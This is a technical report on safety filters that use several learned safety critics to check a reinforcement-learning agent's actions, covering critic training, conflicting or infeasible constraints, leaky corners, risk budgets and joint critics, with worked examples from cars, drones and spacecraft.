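# Infeasible and conflicting constraints when several learned safety critics filter an agent's actions

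## Safety critics, thresholds and the set of allowed actions

A safety filter is a program that checks an agent's actions before they reach the machine the agent controls. At every step, the agent's task policy, usually a neural network trained for the task, uses the current state to propose an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. If that action still leaves a way to avoid failure, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with another action. Engineers have used such filters on cars, aircraft and walking robots, partly because the task policy's objective then doesn't have to include safety. When there are several hazards and a separate check for each, there may be no available action that passes every check, or two checks may require opposite corrections.

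Filters differ in what they substitute for the agent's action. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for people driving in a racing simulator. One does not intervene until the car reaches the edge of the states from which it can still stay safe, and then gives control to a fallback policy. The other looks for the action closest to the driver's own that passes the safety check. Both filters need a forecast of future safety, which a safety critic supplies.

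### From present margin to future margin

The safety margin function $h_i(s)$ gives the present distance from hazard $i$ in state $s$. It is positive when the state is safe and negative once the constraint is violated. Some papers measure harm instead, with positive meaning unsafe, so this report reverses the signs in their formulas. In the racing simulator, the two hazards were leaving the track and hitting another car. Oh and colleagues used the smaller of the two distances as a single margin. A designer could just as easily train a separate critic for each hazard, but that arrangement can deadlock.

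The current margin alone is a poor guide to future safety. In a toy problem from *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a point moving along a line must stay within one unit of the origin and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. At position 0.9, moving outwards at speed 1, the point has a margin of +0.1. But it needs half a unit of distance to stop, so even with full braking it will reach 1.4, where the margin is −0.4.

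A safety critic scores an action by that future low point. For hazard $i$,

$$Q_i(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ h_i(s_t),$$

where the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$ first and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The score is the worst margin the agent will ever see if it takes $a$ now and then does as well as possible. The safety value $V_i(s)=\max_a Q_i(s,a)$ is the best score on offer in the state. For the sliding point the margin is +0.1 and the value is −0.4.

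Nobody can try out every future policy, so the learning methods rely on a relation between one step and the next, called a Bellman equation. With the index dropped it is

$$Q(s,a)=\min\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\},$$

with $s'$ the state that follows. The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin along the best continuation, whichever is smaller.

### Learning the critic from transitions

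The equation uses only quantities that an agent can record, namely the state, the action it took, the margin and the next state $s'$. A learning program stores these transitions, computes the right-hand side for each with its current estimate of $Q$, and moves the left-hand side slightly towards the result. The simulator or the robot supplies $s'$, so nobody has to write down the equations of motion. The running filter doesn't need a dynamics model either, because the critic scores state and action together. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* that a filter with only a value for each state needs such a model to work out where each candidate action would lead.

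Solving the equation on a grid gives more dependable answers, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five variables. The racing critic received 133 numbers at each step, and its training took 12.8 million simulator steps and more than three weeks on one machine.

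The equation is flawed as a learning target because it can have more than one solution. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 5 and parking is its only action. The car stays where it is, so $s'=s$ and the equation becomes $Q=\min\{5,Q\}$. The true score is 5, but $Q=2$ and $Q=-3$ also satisfy the equation, so a program that starts from a wrong guess may never correct it. The update is not a contraction, which would shrink the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least a fixed factor each time.

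Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought in a discounted version that does contract, and they checked what it learned against analytic and numerical solutions:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Hsu and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends now and only the present margin counts. With $\gamma$ below 1, the only solution for the parked car is 5. As an example of one update, if the margin is 2, the best next score is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is $0.01\times 2+0.99\times 0.5=0.515$, and the program moves its old estimate part of the way towards that.

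Any $\gamma$ below 1 distorts the scores somewhat, so Li and colleagues do not accept a critic trained this way as a valid filter until they have verified it separately. The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 in the standard method used as a baseline.

With continuous actions, finding the inner maximum requires a search, so Zhang and colleagues train a second network, a backup actor, to propose the action that the critic scores highest. To handle random next states, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, average over the possible next states inside the minimum, and prove that the update for a fixed policy still contracts. But averaging makes the sign of the value a less reliable indicator of safety. For example, if the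 agent is equally likely to land in a state with value +1 or one with value −0.5, the average is +0.25, which looks safe, although half the time the agent ends up in a state that leads to a violation.

Another common type of critic predicts the probability of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its critic to estimate, from a state and an action, how likely failure is at some later point. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates that risk and allows an action if the estimate is below a threshold. Subtracting the predicted probability from the tolerated one gives a value that is again positive when the action is considered safe. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.03 give +0.07. A margin critic might also output +0.07, but that value would be a distance, so the two are not comparable.

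### The allowed set

An action passes critic $i$ if its score reaches the threshold $\varepsilon_i$. The actions that pass one critic, and those that pass all $n$ of them, are

$$A_i(s)=\{a: Q_i(s,a)\ge\varepsilon_i\},\qquad A(s)=A_1(s)\cap\dots\cap A_n(s).$$

The natural threshold for an exact margin critic is 0. For a learned critic, designers usually set a higher threshold to leave room for error. Raising a threshold can only remove actions from the allowed set. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried a range of thresholds on two simulated driving tasks and chose 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, based on task return and the number of violations. They don't seem to offer a more principled way to choose a threshold.

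For a single critic, the set of allowed actions is non-empty exactly when $V_i(s)\ge\varepsilon_i$. The racing filter uses this fact by varying its threshold with the state, so that an action passes if its score is at least a fixed fraction of $V(s)$. As long as $V(s)$ is not negative, the highest-scoring action always passes, so with an exact critic this filter always has an allowed action. This argument fails with two critics, because the action that scores highest with one may score badly with the other.

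For example, a car may have an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind. One critic covers the obstacle and the other covers the truck. Both thresholds are 0, and the task policy proposes to accelerate.

| Action | Front critic | Rear critic | Which critic accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | +0.4 | −0.3 | Front only |
| Hold speed | −0.2 | +0.1 | Rear only |
| Accelerate (proposed) | −0.9 | +0.5 | Rear only |

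The front critic accepts {brake} and the rear critic accepts {hold, accelerate}. The allowed set is empty because no action is in both sets, even though both safety values are positive, +0.4 in front and +0.5 behind. Holding speed is the max-min action, the one whose worst score is highest, but its worst score is still −0.2.

Chaining two single-hazard filters would not help. Suppose each filter replaces a rejected action with the nearest action its own critic accepts. The front filter changes acceleration to braking, and the rear filter changes braking to holding speed. If the filters keep running in turn, the action alternates between braking and holding speed. If each filter runs only once, the last one determines what the car does.

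### Three ways to find nothing

A filter that reports an empty allowed set may be reporting any of three quite different situations.

A single critic may reject every action. If the obstacle were closer, so that the front scores were −0.1, −0.6 and −1.2, the front critic would reject all three actions. Removing the rear critic would still leave no allowed action, so the truck would no longer be part of the cause.

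The critics may conflict, as in the table, where each accepts at least one action but no action satisfies both. Hsu and colleagues describe the same kind of conflict between reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard. From some states, a controller can either reach its target or avoid failure indefinitely, but not both, because the controls that achieve one are incompatible with those that achieve the other. Solving the two problems separately and combining the answers is therefore not enough.

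A filter may also find no allowed action because its search missed one that exists. It can check every action if there are only three, but with continuous controls it has to sample or optimise. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues sample 1,025 actions, keep the passing one nearest to the proposal, and use the best-scoring sample if none passes. If the allowed actions fill a thousandth of the action range, 1,025 uniform samples will all miss them about 36% of the time. A miss becomes much more likely with more controls. For a robot with 29 joints, if half the range of each joint were acceptable independently of the rest, only about one action in 540 million would pass. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the set of allowed actions is empty, although a single passing sample proves that it is not.

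The same doubt applies to the car's table, since a real brake pedal has intermediate positions. Suppose the scores change linearly between full braking and holding speed. The front critic then accepts everything up to two thirds of the way from braking to holding, and the rear critic accepts only what lies beyond three quarters. The critics still conflict, but the gap between their accepted ranges is only one twelfth of the distance from braking to holding.

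A designer can tell the cases apart by first maximising each critic's score on its own. If a critic's highest score is below the threshold, that critic probably rejects every action, provided the maximisation is good. If every critic accepts some action but the joint search finds none that they all accept, either the critics conflict or the search was poor. Using a backup actor's action instead of maximising takes less compute, but that action may score below the true maximum, so a critic can appear to reject everything when it doesn't.

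### True infeasibility

The infeasibility described so far is apparent infeasibility, which is what the filter finds. True infeasibility means that no policy can avoid every hazard from the current state, whatever the filter finds. Such states occur even in very simple systems. Zhang and colleagues drew starting positions and speeds for the sliding point at random between −1 and 1. Every start lay inside the permitted stretch, but for 350 of the 4,096 evaluation starts, no policy could prevent a later violation.

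The work on optimal filtering by Oh and colleagues gives the exact boundary of the states from which an agent can stay safe forever. A state is failed if any margin in it is negative. A set of non-failed states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the agent inside it forever, whatever random outcomes occur. The largest such set is $\Omega^*$. Oh and colleagues show that from any state outside $\Omega^*$, even one that is not failed, no stationary policy (one that chooses by the present state alone) stays safe forever with probability 1.

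To prove this, suppose some stationary policy stays safe with certainty from a state outside $\Omega^*$, and let $S$ be the set of all states from which that policy stays safe with certainty. Every state that can follow a state in $S$ under the policy must also be in $S$, since otherwise there would be some chance of failure. So $S$ is controlled-invariant, and adding it to $\Omega^*$ gives a larger controlled-invariant set, which contradicts the choice of $\Omega^*$ as the largest.

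A state with an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk lies outside $\Omega^*$, as does a state from which a crash is certain, because failure cannot be avoided with probability 1 from either. Oh and colleagues intend this, because they treat failure as something that must never happen, but in a world with enough randomness $\Omega^*$ may be very small or empty. A designer who can accept small risks has more use for a critic that predicts failure probabilities.

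If the car's motion were deterministic and both critics were exact, the scores in the table would prove that the car is trapped. Any policy that avoided both the obstacle and the truck would have to begin with one of the three actions, and that action would score at least 0 with both critics. None of the three does. Learned critics can be wrong, so their scores don't prove this. If the front critic's score of −0.2 for holding speed were too low by 0.2, the correct score would let holding speed pass both checks, and there would be no deadlock.

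## What combining critics by minimum or maximum guarantees

If the critics are exact and the motion is deterministic, a rejection is conclusive, as it was for the trapped car. Approval is weaker because a positive score from every critic shows only that each hazard can be avoided by some policy, and that policy may differ from one hazard to the next.

Let $G_i(\pi)$ be the worst margin from hazard $i$ when the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An exact critic for hazard $i$ alone, and an exact joint critic that accounts for all hazards together, would give

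$$Q_i(s,a)=\max_\pi G_i(\pi),\qquad Q_J(s,a)=\max_\pi\ \min_i\ G_i(\pi).$$

For any policy $\pi$, the smallest of the $G_i(\pi)$ is no larger than any one of them, and $G_i(\pi)$ is no larger than $Q_i(s,a)$, the best that any policy achieves against hazard $i$. This holds for every policy and every hazard, so

$$Q_J(s,a)\ \le\ \min_i Q_i(s,a).$$

The minimum of separately optimal critics is therefore optimistic. $Q_1$ is the value when every later action is chosen to avoid hazard 1, and $Q_2$ is the same for hazard 2, but the agent can carry out only one sequence of actions.

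A designer can take the minimum of the safety values, or take the minimum of the scores for each action and then look for the best action. The second comes closer to the truth:

$$V_J(s)\ \le\ \max_a\min_i Q_i(s,a)\ \le\ \min_i V_i(s).$$

For the car between the obstacle and the truck, the right-hand side is +0.4, the smaller of +0.4 for braking and +0.5 for accelerating. The middle term is −0.2, the lower of the two critics' scores for holding speed. A program that stored only one value per state for each critic and took the minimum would report the trapped car as safe by a margin of 0.4. Scoring actions removes that mistake because both critics then score the same first action. Their scores can still assume different second actions. The front critic's −0.2 for holding speed may be correct only if the car brakes next, and the rear critic's +0.1 only if the car accelerates next, so the joint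 value could be well below −0.2.

### A two-step trap

Suppose that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, where the agent has only two actions, L and R. L avoids only hazard 1 and R avoids only hazard 2. For example, a car might be approaching a fork too fast to stop, with a flood (hazard 2) on the left road and a fallen tree (hazard 1) on the right.

| State and action | Tree critic | Flood critic | Joint critic |
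|---|---|---|---|
| L at the fork, $s'$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| R at the fork, $s'$ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $a$ on the approach, $s$ | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The last row follows from the Bellman equation if every margin is +1 on the approach. The tree critic's value on the approach comes from its best score at the fork, which is +1 for L. The flood critic's value comes from its score of +1 for R. The joint critic's value comes from a score of −1, because L and R both score −1 at the fork.

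The filter lets $a$ through with the highest score available, and then the allowed set is empty at the fork. Raising the threshold doesn't help. Suppose $s$ also has a side road $b$, which is safe from both hazards, and all three critics score it +0.5. Any threshold that lets $b$ through also lets $a$ through, and a threshold between 0.5 and 1 removes only $b$, the safe action. A filter that picks the max-min action also chooses $a$. Checking earlier doesn't help either, because on a longer road with no turnings both critics would give +1 along its whole length.

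### Leaky corners

The fork is a leaky corner, a state from which the agent can avoid each hazard alone but not all of them together. At such a state, $V_i(s)\ge 0$ for every $i$, but $V_J(s)<0$.

The term comes from reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure or reach a goal. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) describes the "leaking corner issue". To save computation, an engineer splits a system with many state variables into smaller subsystems, computes a value function for each one and recombines the results. The recombined function can differ from a directly computed one, and then it no longer guarantees safety in some states. On their conference poster, He and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent control,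 the disagreement between L and R at the fork.

Suppose an obstacle approaches a car from the front at 1 metre per second, a truck approaches from behind at the same speed, and both stop after one second. The car can drive forwards or backwards at up to 1 metre per second. Reversing at full speed holds the front gap $f$ constant, so the front critic's value is $f$. Driving forwards at full speed holds the rear gap $r$ constant, so the rear critic's value is $r$. But the two gaps together shrink by 2 metres whatever the car does, so it escapes only if $f+r\ge 2$. On a graph of $r$ against $f$, the leaky states fill the triangle below the line $f+r=2$, in the corner where the boundaries of the two single-hazard safe sets meet.

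When the gaps on both sides are 0.8 metres, each critic's value is +0.8 but the joint value is −0.2. A filter that runs every tenth of a second gives hardly any warning of the negative joint value. If the car stands still, each gap shrinks by 0.1 metres per step, and both critics allow this as long as neither gap would fall below zero. The filter can therefore allow standing still eight times in a row, and the allowed set may first become empty when the car is touching both objects.

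Let $S$ be the set of states in which every $V_i(s)$ is at least 0. With exact critics and thresholds of 0, $S$ contains a leaky corner if and only if the critics conflict somewhere in $S$. Suppose first that each state in $S$ has an action that every critic scores at least 0. Taking that action leads to another state in $S$, so the agent can continue forever without a violation, and $S$ contains no leaky corner. Conversely, if $S$ contains no leaky corner, each of its states has an action with a joint score of at least 0. Every separate critic scores that action at least as high, so the critics do not conflict. The minimum therefore classifies every state correctly if and only if the critics conflict nowhere in $S$. Finding no conflict in the agent's present state is not enough, as the road to the fork shows.

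Hand-designed filters must meet the same condition. They often use control barrier functions, which mark out a safe set and limit how fast the controller may let the system approach its boundary. When there are several such functions, the definition in *On the Feasibility and Continuity of Feedback Controllers* (Isaly, Ghanbarpour and colleagues, 2024) requires that some single input satisfy all the limits at once near the boundary. The paper criticises an earlier definition for omitting this requirement. Its method can also verify the condition over a whole region before deployment, but only if the constraints are polynomials and are linear in the control input, apart from a constant term. A neural critic does not have that form, so its designer can usually only sample states and look for conflicts.

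### Hazards with separate controls

If each hazard has controls of its own, the minimum is exact. Suppose a policy consists of two independent parts, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and hazard $i$ depends only on $\pi_i$. Then the agent can carry out the best response to both hazards at once, and

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\min\{G_1(\pi_1),G_2(\pi_2)\}=\min\{\max_{\pi_1}G_1(\pi_1),\ \max_{\pi_2}G_2(\pi_2)\}.$$

Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, reconstructed exact solutions in this way for systems whose parts do not interact. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, extended the result to parts that share some state variables. They work with the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter an unsafe set within a fixed horizon, whatever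 the controller does. With several hazards, the unsafe set is the union of the separate unsafe sets. They prove that its tube is the union of the separate tubes, provided the subsystems have no control in common and no control influences the shared state variables. If an outside disturbance acts on both subsystems, they guarantee only a cautious approximation, which may mark some safe states as unsafe.

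Chen and colleagues' model of a hovering quadrotor has ten state variables and splits into subsystems with separate controls. One command sets the pitch, another the roll and a third the vertical thrust, and each moves the craft along its own axis. Avoiding a wall ahead and a ceiling overhead would therefore use different commands, and the minimum of two exact critics would be exact. Their model of a simple car does not split this way, because the car drives at constant speed, can only steer, and has a heading that affects its motion both east and north. If it has to avoid one wall to the east and another to the north, both critics constrain the same steering command. The controls chosen for the two subsystems may then not agree, and the paper leaves open under what conditions the exact tube can still be recovered.

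Separate controls are not enough if they draw on one limited supply. He et al. therefore limit the control both for each subsystem separately and for the whole system jointly. For example, a boat might have a top speed of 1 in any direction, while a current pushes it at 0.8 towards a wall to the east and at 0.8 towards a wall to the north. The boat can easily avoid either wall alone, since that takes a speed of only 0.8. Avoiding both takes $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2}\approx 1.13$, which is more than its top speed. Similarly, hard braking in a car leaves little tyre grip for steering.

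He et al. prove a condition that must hold wherever a leak occurs, and use it to choose which states' values to recompute. Combined values can be exact when separate controls handle each hazard, but this is probably rare for the learned critics of a car or a walking robot, because the same few motors have to deal with every hazard.

### One fallback policy for every critic

The minimum also becomes exact if all the critics evaluate the same policy, instead of each one looking for its own best policy. Take a fixed fallback policy $\pi$, such as braking to a stop, and let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the worst margin from hazard $i$ if the agent takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$. With deterministic motion there is only one trajectory, and two minima give the same result in either order:

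$$\min_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)=\min_i\min_t h_i(s_t)=\min_t\min_i h_i(s_t)=Q_J^\pi(s,a).$$

Since no fixed policy does better than the best one, the unknown joint score lies between two numbers that separate critics can supply:

$$\min_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ Q_J(s,a)\ \le\ \min_i Q_i(s,a).$$

For the approach to the fork, with "always go left" as the fallback, the lower number (−1) is correct and the upper number (+1) is wrong.

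A shared fallback also prevents later deadlocks. If an action scores at least 0 with every critic, following $\pi$ from the next state avoids every hazard, so the action $\pi$ recommends there will also pass every critic. With separately optimal critics, the next state may have no action that passes them all.

However, the filter also rejects situations that a better policy would survive. In the squeeze, suppose the front gap is 2 metres, the rear gap is 0.5 metres, and the fallback is to stand still. The rear gap would end at −0.5 metres, so the filter reports danger. But the car would finish with 0.25 metres on both sides if it drove forwards at 0.75 metres per second.

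*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) computes a score of this kind from a model of the system. It simulates a backup controller over a finite horizon, takes the smallest margin along the trajectory, and checks that the trajectory ends in a region where the controller is known to keep the system safe. Without the last check, a trajectory could look safe and crash just after the horizon. The method examines the trajectory only at sample times and assumes that nothing goes wrong in between.

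Learned critics trained in the same way do not necessarily evaluate the same policy. If each critic has its own backup actor, the critics evaluate different policies, and the minimum of their scores can be as misleading as it was at the fork.

Random motion breaks the equality even when the policy is the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent meets hazard 1 or hazard 2, with a score of −1 for the hazard it meets and +1 for the other. A critic that averages over outcomes, like the one by Rao and colleagues, would score each hazard at 0. The action passes both critics at a threshold of 0, although the joint score is −1 because the agent always meets one of the hazards.

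Discounting also leaves only an inequality. For a fixed policy, the discounted score gives the present margin a weight of $1-\gamma$, and the smaller of that margin and the next state's score a weight of $\gamma$, so a smaller margin can only lower it. The joint margin is never larger than any single margin, so the discounted joint score is never larger than the minimum of the discounted separate scores. It can easily be smaller. Let the agent pass from a first state to a second one and stay there, with $\gamma=0.9$:

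| | Margin in the first state | Margin in the second state | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.22 |
| Hazard 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Both together | 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 |

The minimum of the separate scores is +0.22 and the joint score is −0.08. Without discounting, both would be −0.2. The critic for hazard 1 is part of the problem, because its large present margin outweighs the coming violation in its score. The joint critic uses a present margin of only 1, set by hazard 2, which is too small to outweigh the violation. The difference between the minimum and the joint score is $3(1-\gamma)$, so it shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03 when $\gamma$ rises to 0.99.

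### Failure probabilities and the risk budget

Critics that predict probabilities do not add up to an exact total either, because the total depends on how often the failures coincide. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent eventually runs into hazard $i$ if it takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The probability $p$ that it runs into at least one hazard satisfies

$$\max_i p_i\ \le\ p\ \le\ \sum_i p_i.$$

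The lower bound holds because any run that meets hazard $i$ meets at least one hazard. The upper bound, called the union bound, holds because the sum counts each failing run once for every hazard it meets, and so at least once. If three critics predict 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, the total risk lies between 0.05 and 0.12. It is 0.05 if every run that meets the first or third hazard also meets the second, 0.12 if no run meets more than one hazard, and about 0.115 if the hazards are independent.

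If the filter checks each of these predictions against a tolerance of 0.1, all three pass by at least 0.05, although the total risk may be 0.12. In general, a tolerance of $\delta$ for each of $n$ hazards guarantees a total of no more than $n\delta$. A designer who wants the total to stay below $\delta$ has to give each hazard its own tolerance $\delta_i$, with these tolerances adding up to $\delta$.

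Dividing the risk budget equally among hazards is simple, but it can reject actions whose total risk is within the budget. With a budget of 0.1 for three hazards, each gets about 0.033, so the filter rejects an action with predicted risks of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, even though they sum to 0.08. Comparing the sum with the budget avoids this, since an action then passes exactly when some division of the budget would have allowed it. However, a rejection no longer shows which critic caused it.

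Even the sum can be far too cautious. If ten critics all predict the same crash, each with probability 0.02, the sum is 0.2 but the true risk is 0.02. Each hazard's share of the allowed risk also becomes very small when there are many hazards. A total of 0.001 divided equally among twenty hazards leaves 0.00005 for each, or one failure in 20,000 runs, which few training sets are large enough to measure.

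The union bound also requires all the predictions to refer to the same policy. If each critic predicts the risk under the policy that best avoids its own hazard, both predictions on the road to the fork are 0, so their sum is 0 even though the agent is certain to fail. Only the lower bound still holds, because the total risk under any policy is at least the smallest achievable risk from each hazard alone.

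### Where the maximum is cautious

Some safety requirements have alternatives. A drone near a school might have to be either above 10 metres or outside the school yard at every moment. Its margin for the combined requirement is the larger of the two separate margins, and an exact critic for it would give

$$Q_{\text{or}}(s,a)=\max_\pi\ \min_t\ \max_i\ h_i(s_t)\ \ge\ \max_i Q_i(s,a).$$

The inequality holds because a policy that always satisfies one of the requirements always satisfies the combination. Combining separate critics by maximum is cautious here because it gives a lower bound on the true score, but it misses policies that switch from satisfying one requirement to satisfying the other. Suppose the drone has to land because its battery is running out. It crosses the yard at 15 metres and comes down outside. The drone fails the position requirement at the start and the height requirement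 at the end, so both separate scores are negative, but it satisfies at least one requirement at every moment.

If only a single moment matters, the maximum is exact, because there is no minimum over time and the two maxima can be taken in either order. For example, a vehicle hits a rectangular obstacle only if its east-west and north-south positions are both within the rectangle at the same time, so it avoids the obstacle if either coordinate is outside. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) showed that for a single moment the two coordinates can be solved separately and recombined exactly, even if both depend on the same steering. For a simple car model, they needed about 80 minutes to solve the three-dimensional problem directly on a fine grid and about 30 seconds by decomposition, with indistinguishable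 results.

The tubes for a whole horizon cannot be recombined in this way, because they do not record when each coordinate enters its forbidden range. Chen and colleagues instead compute the unsafe states for each moment and take the union over all moments. They state that this gives the exact tube as long as none of those sets is empty. That condition seems too weak. Consider a car that must drive at between 1 and 2 metres per second and starts 2 metres before a one-metre unsafe stretch. For any single moment in the next three seconds, it can choose a speed that puts it outside the stretch at that moment. No set for a single moment therefore contains the car's starting state, yet the car cannot avoid crossing the stretch. Adding a second, much longer unsafe stretch far down the road makes all the sets non-empty and changes nothing for this car. The union lies inside the true tube whether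 or not any of the sets is empty, so it can miss unsafe states.

The maximum is more useful to a filter for choosing among several fallback policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$. For each policy, the filter takes the minimum over the hazards, and then it takes the best policy:

$$\max_k\ \min_i\ Q_i^{\pi_k}(s,a)\ \le\ Q_J(s,a).$$

With deterministic motion and no discounting, each inner minimum is the exact joint score of a policy the agent could follow, so the largest of them is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve. Adding a fallback policy can enlarge the allowed set but never makes the combined score too high. The filter must take the minimum over hazards before the maximum over policies. If it chose the best policy for each hazard first, each hazard would again be scored under its own policy. On the road to the fork, with "go left" and "go right" as the fallbacks, the correct order gives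 −1 and the reversed order gives +1.

Ong and colleagues use the same idea for spacecraft, where weak thrusters leave only a small certified region around each resting state. Each region has its own backup controller, and a filter built for one region confines the craft to it. The union of these regions is also safe, because at any point in it, at least one region's controller can keep the craft inside that region. In simulations of orientation control and position holding, the union was much larger than the region a standard filter could certify.

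Knowing that the union is safe is not enough to give a smooth controller for it. The usual conditions require one control input to respect the barrier functions of all the regions, but each function guarantees a suitable input only inside its own region. Ong and colleagues therefore relax the condition for any function that is not currently equal to the largest. Where two functions tie for the largest, neither condition is relaxed and one input must meet both, so conflict is again possible where the regions meet. Their guarantee depends on a compatibility condition that rules out this conflict.

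The maximum is also useful for combining several cautious estimates of the same hazard. Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, split a system into subsystems that each leave out some state variables, and assume that the missing variables take their worst possible values within certain bounds. Each subsystem then gives a value no higher than the true one, so the largest of these values is the closest to it. For linear systems, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes earlier methods that achieve the same by intersecting the unsafe sets of the subsystems. This argument needs proven lower bounds. Without them, taking the maximum of several learned critics for one hazard selects the one that overestimates most.

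### When positive means harm

Some papers use a harm $c_i=-h_i$ instead of each margin $h_i$. This swaps minimums and maximums, because $\min_i h_i=-\max_i c_i$, and it also reverses each inequality.

| | Positive means safe | Positive means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment of a trajectory | Minimum over time | Maximum over time |
| Best policy | Maximum over policies | Minimum over policies |
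| Avoid every hazard | Minimum of the critics, which may be too high | Maximum of the critics, which may be too low |
| Satisfy at least one requirement | Maximum of the critics, which may be too low | Minimum of the critics, which may be too high |

Both versions of the third row are optimistic, and both versions of the last row are cautious. Failure probabilities already follow the harm convention, so the largest of them is a lower bound on the total risk. Isaly and colleagues also use this convention, since a state is safe in their notation when every barrier function is at most zero.

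The words "over-approximation" and "under-approximation" are also ambiguous, because they may refer to a set or to a score. Li and Chen call their result an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every unsafe state and perhaps some safe ones, but the same result underestimates the safety value.

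## Training one critic for all hazards together

Separate critics are optimistic because each one can assume a different continuation. To prevent this, a designer can take the minimum before training instead of after it. The learning program computes the joint margin $h(s)=\min_i h_i(s)$ for every stored state and trains a single critic on it:

$$Q_J(s,a)=\min\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a'}Q_J(s',a')\,\}.$$

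With a single critic, the maximum is taken over scores that already include every hazard, so the next action it selects has to account for all the hazards. Oh and colleagues trained their racing critic this way.

At the fork in the two-step trap, the joint critic scores both L and R at −1. One backup for action $a$ on the approach, where the margin is +1, then gives

$$Q_J(s,a)=\min\{1,\ \max(-1,-1)\}=-1.$$

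The joint critic rejects $a$ but still accepts the safe side road $b$, so a filter with a threshold of 0 now sends the car down the side road.

The order of the updates matters during training. Suppose every score starts at 0 and $\gamma=0.99$. The first target for $a$ is $0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0=+0.01$, and the critic accepts $a$. After later updates lower the scores of L and R to −1, the target for $a$ falls to $0.01-0.99=-0.98$.

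Discounting can still hide the trap if the last turning is far from the fork. If the score at the fork is −1 and there are no turnings before it, the discounted joint score $n$ steps earlier is $1-2\gamma^n$. This becomes positive at 7 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and at 69 steps for $\gamma=0.99$, or about 3.5 seconds for a filter that runs 20 times a second.

The same method works for requirements that can be met in more than one way. For the drone that must always be either above 10 metres or outside the school yard, training on the larger of the two margins gives the exact critic.

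### What the joint critic costs

Separate critics can learn from separate data. A critic for the obstacle ahead needs transitions with an obstacle ahead, whether or not a truck was behind. The joint critic is only worth having where the hazards interact, so it needs transitions from those states, which may be rare. If a car has an obstacle close in front during 2% of its driving and a truck close behind during 2%, and the two are independent, both are close in 40 of every 100,000 transitions. The designer can compute the joint margin for any stored state afterwards, but this doesn't add states the agent never visited. The designer can start episodes between the two hazards in a simulator, but this is harder to arrange on a real road.

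Adding a hazard changes the joint margin, so the designer has to retrain the critic. Until the retraining is done, the designer can use the smaller of the old joint critic's score and a new single-hazard critic's score. This is an upper bound on the new joint score, but it is too high wherever avoiding the new hazard conflicts with avoiding the old ones.

The minimum also compares quantities that may have different units. Suppose a walking robot is 0.3 radians from tipping over and 4 metres from a wall. The joint margin is 0.3, and if the tilt stays the same, the wall doesn't affect it until the robot is within 0.3 metres. If the tilt margin were multiplied by 10, the wall would start to affect the minimum at 3 metres. With an exact, undiscounted critic and a threshold of 0, the choice of scale makes no difference, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign.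 But scale does matter for a learned critic, whose errors do not shrink with the margin. Without rescaling, a threshold of 0.1 would require 10 centimetres of clearance from the wall and 0.1 radians of tilt margin, which is a third of what the robot has left.

A single score also no longer identifies the hazard behind a rejection. The score of −0.98 on the approach to the fork could come from the tree, the flood or the conflict between them. An engineer reading the log would want to know which, and a filter needs the same information if it has to decide which hazard to give lower priority. Keeping the separate critics for diagnosis partly solves this problem. If they all accept the action and the joint critic rejects it, the likely cause is a conflict between hazards.

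### Giving the critic the list of hazards

The relevant hazards may change from task to task. $n$ hazards can form $2^n-1$ non-empty lists, so training a joint critic for each list soon becomes impractical. A constraint-conditioned critic avoids this by taking the list $c$ as an extra input. It outputs a score $Q(s,a,c)$ and learns from the margin $h(s,c)=\min_{i\in c}h_i(s)$. The next state doesn't depend on $c$, so training can reuse each stored transition with every list.

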